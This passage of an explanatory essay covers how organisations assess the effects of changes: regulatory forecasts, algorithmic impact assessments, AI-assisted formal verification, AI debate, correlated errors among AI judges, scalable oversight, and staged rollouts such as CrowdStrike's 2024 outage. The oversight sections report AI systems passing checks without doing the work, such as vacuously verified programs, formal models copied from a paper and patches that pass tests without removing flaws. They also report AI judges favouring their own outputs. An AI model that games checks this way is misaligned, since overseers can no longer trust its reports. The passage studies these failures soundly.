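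Some forecasts were too pessimistic. Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, consistently cost less per unit than expected. Equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power station smoke typically caught about 95% of the gas, while analysts had expected 80% to 85%.

Counting overestimates can also make forecasts look more biased than they are. Suppose one kind of rule costs $70 million three times out of four and $190 million the fourth time. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who always forecast $100 million would be right on average but would overestimate three times out of four.

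Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 more comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *Presume Much*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, cites the same research as evidence that regulators "generally bungle their estimates". Of 22 forecasts of benefits, ten were at least 25% too high, six were relatively accurate and six were too low. The two descriptions are compatible because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average, but anyone relying on a single forecast is exposed to its full error.

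Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked for the causes of such errors in studies of 13 US environmental rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways that forecasters had not anticipated. Such surprises can be welcome, because companies have a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply.

These studies provide less evidence about system-wide effects than about direct ones. Harrington and colleagues left out indirect costs, such as discouraged investment, largely because they could not find measurements of these costs for individual rules.

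### Algorithmic impact assessments

Some governments now require assessments of their own software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a system to make or support decisions about people. Staff answer questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and their answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision.

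A score above 50% on the questionnaire puts a system on one of the higher levels. A department that reports enough measures to reduce the risk can deduct 15% from the score. A system that scored 58% would then fall below 50%, and the department could let it make decisions without direct human involvement. The deduction is reasonable if the measures work, but staff complete the questionnaire before anyone can know whether they do.

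There is little evidence on whether structured assessments predict harm, but one case is documented in detail. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a system for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city consulted experts and benefit recipients and tested the system for bias. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers adjusted the data, which largely removed the difference. In a pilot with real applications, the adjusted system instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not perform well enough to justify its use, and the city abandoned it.

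The assessment found a problem that the city might otherwise have missed, but the tests did not reveal the new bias because they were run on past applications. The benefit recipients could not have predicted which groups the system would wrongly flag either. However, they had objected to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, and no adjustment to the data could have addressed that objection.

### The Collingridge dilemma

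Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check easily because it had used the system only in a pilot. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The bank faces the same dilemma with its AI system for recommending patches. Before buying it, the directors could reject it in one meeting, but they would know little about its long-term effects. Three years later, they might find that nobody on the staff can judge a patch without it. By then the bank would have lost the people it needed to go back to the old way.

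Structured assessments can ease the dilemma by helping organisations learn about some effects earlier. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while a system is still a rough idea, because changing a diagram is cheaper than changing a product. An organisation that adopts a finished solution has missed that opportunity, but it can still change its own procedures before its staff come to depend on the solution.

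Collingridge doubted that better forecasts could solve the problem and favoured decisions that people could later correct. Regulators already do this to some extent. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends giving companies a choice of ways to comply and including escape hatches in case costs are much higher than expected. The dilemma is also a matter of degree, since assessors of a new road know a good deal about its noise before anyone builds it but less about where people will live once it opens.

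### Objections to assessments

Critics complain that people complete assessments to satisfy a rule rather than to find problems. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers describes developers who follow the official guidance, fix what it reveals and treat any other problem as somebody else's concern. A more thorough method would not change this attitude, because people can fill in an STPA table as mechanically as any other form.

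Other organisations may not complete the paperwork at all. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

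Defenders of assessments can reply that even a reluctant assessor may notice something, and that publishing assessments lets outsiders find what the assessor missed. An organisation can also check whether its assessments ever change its decisions. If the bank has assessed 200 patches without delaying, altering or rejecting any, either the patches are unusually good or the assessments are a formality.

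A second complaint is that the proposer usually pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again. The proposer can also influence whether an assessment takes place. Under Australia's environmental law, projects that may have a significant impact must be referred to the minister, who decides whether they need approval. ANAO, the national audit office, counted 6,253 referrals, of which 1,846 needed approval, but this count leaves out any harmful projects that nobody referred.

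The evidence on costs suggests that incentives matter. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials greatly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. Federal subsidies favoured large projects, so the officials had a reason to be optimistic. Harrington and colleagues found no pattern of regulators understating the cost of their own rules, although they might also be expected to do so. One likely reason is that the companies subject to a rule complain loudly if the forecast is too low. Proposers know their projects best, so it makes sense for them to supply the information, provided that somebody with a reason to object can see it and respond. For the bank, this could be the payments team, which would have to deal with the angry customers.

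Finally, assessors can protect themselves by making predictions too vague to be wrong, such as "The patch may cause some disruption." *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) recommends stating predictions as clearly as possible so that others can evaluate them. For example, the bank's analysts could predict that no more than one payment in 1,000 will take longer than ten seconds in the week after installation.

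Assessors can give a range and a probability when a precise number would suggest more confidence than they have. For example, they could predict a 90% chance that between one and five payments in 1,000 will be late. A single outcome outside the range would not prove them wrong, but they would be overconfident if outcomes fell outside their 90% ranges in half of their assessments.

Even a clear prediction is useless for learning if nobody measures the result. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, found that assessments of artificial waterways in Western Australia were encouragingly accurate, but they could not check many of the predictions because the monitoring data did not exist. Agencies have little reason to collect such data because, as Harrington and colleagues note, the results may be embarrassing. The bank could avoid this by assigning the count of late payments, before installation,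 to someone who did not make the prediction.

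## Can AI systems and computer-checked proofs do the assessing?

A bank with more patches than its staff can assess could delegate some of the assessment to machines. A computer-checked proof can establish that software has a stated property for every possible input, even if nobody reads the proof. An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody has specified in advance, but its judgement may be wrong.

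### Proving a simple property

Suppose a programmer writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. There is also an assumption that the list is not empty.

The program reads the numbers in order and stores the largest so far. After the first number, the stored value is the largest of those read. If this is true at any point, it is still true after the next number, because the program replaces the stored value if the new number is larger and keeps it otherwise. So it is true at the end, however long the list is. Tests would show this only for the lists tested.

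As in mathematics, a small program can check each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The checker does not assess whether the specification is adequate. If the programmer forgot the first condition, a program that returned 8 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification that requires only that the result is not negative, which a program that returns 0 for the same list would satisfy.

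Vempaty and colleagues also found that programs can pass verification without being shown to do what they should. Using another team's method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to short programming problems and checked them with a verification tool called Dafny. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their results, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The method was never meant to prove general correctness, so the 99.1% figure doesn't measure it. In the team's own system, which does require a link to a specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

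Assumptions can make a proof worthless too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The AI's translation added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

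### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most organisations. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of a small operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

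The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. For each test, the proof shows that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

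The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers much more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas the new proofs would hold even for an image library that produced the wrong pictures, provided it never crashed. The new proofs also leave out parts of each library that the tests don't use, and they describe a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers have x86 processors, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the complete run of an x86 program.

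Even so, this greatly changes what an organisation can ask for. A supplier could once say that a proof of crash safety was unaffordable, but that excuse is getting weaker.

#### The part that people still have to trust

AI also changes how much people have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that state what the code should do and how the processor works. People have to trust those 26,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 130 hours, compared with 32,500 hours for the proof.

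Mistakes in the trusted part can survive for a long time. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that a formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, had described a different function from the official one since its first version in August 2024. The checker never exposed the mismatch because the developers had told it to accept without proof that the code matched the specification. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company responsible for the specification, but its complaint concerns published code that others can inspect.

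The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified file-compression program. The test exposed a memory fault in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write and verify the program. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles adds that these properties are harder to define the closer the software is to the user. A database has a fairly precise job, like a car's engine, but user-facing software is more like the car's seat, and there is no formula for a comfortable seat.

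### Why proofs about parts don't add up

Suppose a hospital's ward software has been proved to confirm each discharge within an hour of the patient's medicines arriving, and the pharmacy's software has been proved to send the medicines within an hour of the ward confirming the discharge. Both proofs are correct, but no patient ever goes home, because each program is waiting for the other.

Each proof shows what one part will do if the rest of the system behaves in a certain way. To combine the proofs, somebody has to prove, without circular reasoning, that the rest of the system does behave that way. Here the hospital could have the pharmacy send medicines when a doctor orders them, and then prove that every order leads to a discharge within two hours.

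Engineers sometimes postpone proving that the parts work together because it is difficult. SP1, for example, produces short proofs that another program ran correctly. According to an Ethereum Foundation review of SP1's formal verification, the developers had proved statements about separate parts, called chips, but had assumed that the mechanism binding those statements together was correct. They disclosed this assumption, as good practice requires, but a buyer who heard only that the parts were verified would probably not think to ask about the mechanism.

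The hospital's problem is harder because its system includes people. Nobody can prove that a doctor will order the medicines before lunch. An engineer can assume it, but then the proof doesn't cover the days when the doctor doesn't.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover software's effects on the world as well as the software itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations must.

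| Part | What it provides | Example for scheduling software |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings | What happens to patients under each timetable |
| Safety specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | The recovery ward never runs out of beds |
| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure | A proof that no timetable from the AI overfills the ward in the model |

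A verifier on its own can check only what the software produces from its inputs. The world model lets it check what happens next, which is where system-wide effects occur. The guarantee is then only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability of at least

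(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the hospital's model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any day. If a proof shows that the ward in the model never runs out of beds for a year, the probability that the real ward never runs out is at least 0.999^365, or about 69%.

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

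This last argument is weaker than the others. An AI might predict the world well without anyone being able to extract a model that people can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against being understandable. To avoid this trade-off, they suggest listing everything people might do and requiring safety in every case. The hospital, for example, could allow for surgeons booking slots of any length up to double what they need. But if the list includes everything plausible, the verifier may reject every useful timetable.

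Evidence from software suggests that even much simpler models are hard to get right. Tolmach and Klaus describe SysMoBench, a test in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing programs. When asked to model one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of a published paper on the method the program uses. Its model passed every check but had little to do with the program. Across leading AI systems, the models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code. A hospital would have the same problem if an AI modelled the discharge procedure in its handbook instead of the one its nurses follow.

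The proposal also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. An organisation that could list those effects would already have done most of the assessment. The approach looks more practical for narrow dangers, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with, for example, DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In late 2025 the agency dropped a plan to fund a new organisation to build the AI component, because commercial AI was improving so quickly. The programme has since concentrated on tools for writing and checking the models and specifications.

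### Critics and debates

An organisation without a specification can still ask an AI system to review a proposal. If the directors cannot judge the review either, they can have a second AI criticise it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

Debate can let a judge settle a question that would take too long to work through. Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 invoices total £2 million and its opponent disagrees. The first AI has to give a subtotal for each half. The judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to £2 million, so if the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the first AI has to divide it again. After ten rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge can read it.

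This works because the claim divides neatly and the opponent can find the faulty half. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that debaters could make arguments so complicated that opponents knew they contained a mistake but could not locate it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that a modified form of debate avoids this problem, as long as small errors in judging the steps don't greatly change the conclusion. That condition may fail for tightly coupled systems, in which small differences can have large effects.

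Experiments with human judges have been fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. The debates improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the single adviser. AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 59.8% for AI judges without such roles.

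Debate helped, but the human judges still got about three claims in ten wrong, even though these claims had established answers that the debaters could draw on. If two AI systems debated whether a hospital ward could cope with more operations, both might argue well without knowing the deciding fact, such as that the pharmacy closes at four, and the judge would not hear it. A critic is therefore more useful if it can ask staff questions or look at records.

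AI judges can also miss many errors when there is no debate. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, another verification tool. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and the AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

### Shared errors and a preference for their own work

Catalini and colleagues warned that AI checkers would share blind spots with the systems they check, but did not estimate how often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

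Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful patches. If their errors are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if the second reviewer misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. In the second case, a bank that assumed the errors were unrelated would expect 10 of every 1,000 harmful patches to get past both reviewers, when 50 would.

AI judges also tend to prefer text that resembles their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries more highly than people did. Models that were better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it, so removing the author's name may not remove the bias. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled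 their own. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the bias may be stronger or weaker now.

The preference is most dangerous when the same model proposes a change and reviews it. It is also a problem when an organisation asks an AI to choose between an AI's plan and one by its own staff, because the model may favour the AI's plan for reasons unrelated to the plan's effects.

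### Faults that people missed

AI reviewers nevertheless find many faults that people overlook. In the work on the 123 libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's software into formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm and criticise loose claims about AI proofs, accept that these bugs were real.

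Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, which are closer to system-wide effects. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how software should work, such as that a refund should never exceed the original payment. It usually causes no crash, so automated tools rarely detect it. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to look for these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A proof can't find a violation of a rule that nobody has written down, but a language model can often guess the rule.

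Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports that in its trials formal verification exposed bugs that leading AI models had missed. The company was reporting on its own methods, but the result is plausible because a proof has to cover every case, while a reviewer can overlook one.

An AI that finds a fault can still be poor at fixing it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious security flaws. Few of the patches fully closed the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and a bank that ran only those tests would have approved them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

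An AI reviewer's specific warnings, like a human critic's, are easier to check than its approvals, but checking them still takes time. Suppose ten of 1,000 patches are harmful, and the reviewer flags nine of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The payments team then has to investigate about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false.

### Who checks the checker?

When nobody in an organisation can judge an answer, nobody can directly judge whether a reviewer was right to approve it. A second reviewer's judgement of the first would be just as hard to check. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied chains in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 Elo points stronger (the rating scale used in chess) would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the task was to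 find a deliberately hidden fault in code. These were simplified games, but the results suggest that a method that works for one kind of question may fail for another.

Testing the checker on cases with known answers is a partial solution. The bank could give its AI reviewer 20 old patches that caused outages, mixed with harmless ones. If the reviewer flags 16 of the 20, it catches roughly 80% of that kind of fault. The bank should use incidents that were never made public, because the model's training data may include accounts of famous ones. Even then, the test covers only faults that somebody eventually found.

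Vempaty and colleagues describe a similar check for specifications, called Post2Exe, which runs a specification against right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good specification accepts 7 and rejects 0. One that requires only a non-negative number accepts both, so the check quickly shows that it is too weak. A hospital could test its requirements for scheduling software in the same way, by checking whether they would have ruled out last winter's worst week.

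Independent checkers help most when they have different information as well as different makers. One AI could read a proposal's documents, another could look only at records of how the wards had operated, and a nurse could comment without seeing either AI's report. The directors could then investigate any points of disagreement. They would learn less from agreement, especially between two AI systems trained on much the same text.

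Organisations can also keep records comparing a checker's judgements with what happens afterwards. These records won't show which rejected changes would have been harmless, because those changes were never made. They also accumulate slowly. If a hospital needs a winter to learn whether an approval was right, the AI company may have replaced the model by then. The hospital can run the new model on the old cases to see whether it does better, as long as someone kept the original proposals and a record of what was known at the time.

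## Can organisations learn the wider effects by releasing a solution in stages?

A hospital or bank that cannot judge a solution in advance can release it in stages, introducing it to a small part of the system, watching the results, and expanding it if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal harm that nobody predicted, even when nobody understands what causes it. Staged release works badly when the harm builds up slowly or affects people nobody is watching.

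### What a staged release needs

A bank might install a patch on a random 5% of its payment servers and have a program compare their failed payments with those on the other servers. If the patched servers do clearly worse, the program removes the patch. Engineers call the patched servers a canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.

The bank can detect only the outcomes it measures, so if the patch delays payments without making them fail, this program will let it through. The bank needs the unpatched servers for comparison because payments could start failing everywhere that afternoon for another reason. Picking at random also matters. Companies often start with their own staff or with volunteers, who may have newer equipment or more patience than everyone else.

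A trial also takes time. If one payment in 1,000 normally fails, the bank should expect about ten failures in the first 10,000 payments on the patched servers, but chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time. After 100,000 payments, 150 failures instead of the expected 100 would almost certainly mean something was wrong. A large bank might handle that many payments in minutes, but a hospital that performs 30 operations a day would need nine years to perform that many.

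Finally, the bank needs to be able to restore the servers to working order by removing the patch, although this reopens the security flaw that the patch closed.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later because it was crashing computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the economic effects were broad because so many businesses relied on CrowdStrike.

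CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the latent defect that caused the crashes. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. At first, every rule of this type accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing one. When one of the July rules required a specific value there, the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The program that checked the rules before release missed the defect because it was written as if all 21 values would be present.

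Rules of this type had passed a stress test in March, and four releases in March and April had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike cited this record as one of its reasons for trusting the July rules. But none of the earlier rules had used the last field, so their success was not evidence that a rule using it would work.

Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike released changes to its program code in stages, starting with its own computers and moving on to early adopters. It did not stage rule files, which it classed as data and used to respond quickly to new attacks. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports testimony that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers in one session. Classing the files as data was a poor guide to their risk, because data could crash a computer just as code could. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike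 Exec*, the company now treats these updates as code.

A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the crashes happened quickly and were obvious. If the first stage had included 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small initial group, then to progressively larger groups of customers. It collects data from each group before moving to the next, and rolls the rules back if it finds a problem.

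However, rollback would not have helped the first 85,000 computers. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed needed repair. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it.

### When a trial harms its own comparison group

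People often compete with one another, unlike the servers in the bank's trial. For example, a charity might coach half the jobseekers in a town with 200 jobseekers and 100 jobs. If 60 of the coached jobseekers and 40 of the others find work, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. Yet 100 people have jobs, as many as without the coaching, because ten coached people took jobs that uncoached people would otherwise have got.

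A spillover is an effect of a trial on people or parts of the system that were not given the solution. Economists call a spillover displacement when it takes something from others. Displacement inflates the trial's result by making the comparison group worse off.

A smaller trial does not solve the problem. The table assumes that a coached person is always one and a half times as likely to find work as an uncoached person in the same town.

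| People coached | Coached people who find work | Uncoached people who find work | Gain in the trial | Total jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | – | 100 |
| 10 | 73% | 49% | 24 points | 100 |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 190 | 51% | 34% | 17 points | 100 |
| 200 | 50% | – | – | 100 |

When only ten people are coached, the comparison group is barely harmed, so the trial accurately measures what coaching does for those ten, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone were coached. *Are Active Labor Market Policies Directed at Firms Effective?* similarly argues that, in trials with employers, the scale of the programme and the state of the labour market both affect what the result means.

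In the table, uncoached people do worse in a town where half the jobseekers receive coaching (40%) than in one where nobody does (50%). A researcher could detect this displacement by varying the share of people coached from town to town and comparing how uncoached people do.

### Measuring displacement in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this with a French government programme in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012; final version 2013). The programme paid private agencies to help jobseekers under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had usually been out of work for six months or more. The agencies received most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and stayed employed.

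The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which jobseekers would receive the offer. In the 47 areas without the programme, they could observe how jobseekers fared when nobody nearby had this extra help.

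The main results are for people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same areas. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas without the programme. Compared with people in those areas, the people offered help therefore gained only about 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. In the weakest labour markets, this displacement reached 7.7 points. After a year, even the advantage over others in the same areas had disappeared.

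Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on total employment. For every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme, while 48 of about 2,300 others in the same areas failed to find one because of it. In an ordinary trial, the programme would have appeared to create 57 jobs. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme reduced total employment, but they provide little evidence that it increased it.

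The experiment could not confirm the theory's prediction that displacement grows with the share of people offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% reached only another 9.5% of young jobseekers. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that only 35% of those offered the programme enrolled. The researchers had no data on displacement among less educated jobseekers, so total displacement may have been larger than they measured.

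Displacement does not always occur. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on those left out. The risk is greatest when people in a trial compete for something scarce, such as jobs in a recession or beds on a full ward.

### Trials on whole groups

The French study used a cluster design, which assigns a solution to whole groups, such as towns or hospitals. This keeps most spillovers inside a group, but it requires many groups, because people in the same group tend to have similar results. Statisticians often estimate how much information remains with the formula

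effective number of people = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ, from 0 to 1, is how alike they are. A trial with 100 patients in each of 20 hospitals has 2,000 patients. If ρ is 0.05, they provide only as much information as 336 unrelated patients. An organisation with a single hospital cannot run such a trial on its own.

An organisation could instead use a switchback design, which repeatedly turns a solution on and off for the whole system. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how online platforms treat an entire city as one unit. If a taxi app gave half its drivers new prices, those drivers might take customers from the other half. With a switchback, all the drivers have the new prices on some days and the old ones on others.

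The main difficulty is carryover. If a hospital turned its scheduling software off on Monday, patients from the operations it scheduled for Sunday would still fill the recovery ward. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) finds that, in its model, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error therefore requires an experiment at least eight times as long. Ignoring the results for a while after each switch helps considerably, but a hospital that switched every week and ignored the first two days would discard 29% of its data.

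Another problem with a longer experiment is that the system may change during it, as *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that regular cycles and other changes made at the same time can affect the results. An organisation that adopts dozens of AI-written changes a week may find it hard to keep everything else steady for long enough.

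### Effects that appear late, rarely or only at full scale

Neither design would help much with effects that build up slowly. If new software exhausted the ward staff over a winter, they would be about as tired in the weeks when it was off as in the weeks when it was on, and a switchback would show no effect. The hospital might do better to track something that changes early, such as how much overtime the staff work.

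A staged release can also easily miss faults that appear only under rare conditions. If a fault appears only when three conditions coincide, which happens on average one day in 200, a 30-day trial has about a 14% chance of including such a day. The defect behind Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 had been dormant for more than three months, so a cautious rollout over several weeks would probably have missed it.

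Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the solution. For example, an update might make each of a company's servers send twice as many requests to a shared database that normally runs at 60% of its capacity. With 1% of the servers updated, the load rises to 60.6%, which nobody would notice, and with 10% updated it rises to 66%. The database reaches its limit when two thirds of the servers have the update, and a full release would require 120% of its capacity.

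Comparing updated servers with the others would not give a warning, because they all use the same database and would slow down together. The company would have to monitor the database itself and predict its future load. That takes some foresight, because somebody has to realise that the servers share it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The company in that example could at least see all its own servers. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, through an interaction between many firms' trading programs. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,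 whatever the price.

This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. If volume tripled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's target would rise from 900 to 2,700, even if nobody wanted to hold more contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the official report warned that high volume does not necessarily mean a liquid market, where people can trade easily without moving the price much.

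By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The fall spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading during the crash. Together, the firms that bought and sold throughout the day never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts. They could probably have absorbed a trial sale of 750 contracts easily, so the mutual fund company would have learned little from one. It also could not run its program against copies of everyone else's. Each firm could test its own program, but the collapse depended on how all the programs interacted under pressure.

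#### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safeguard automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, about half a percent either way for these contracts. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level.

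The safeguard interrupted the feedback loop and gave buyers time to return, without anyone first having to identify the program responsible or work out why prices were falling. Nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but the timing suggests that the safeguard helped.

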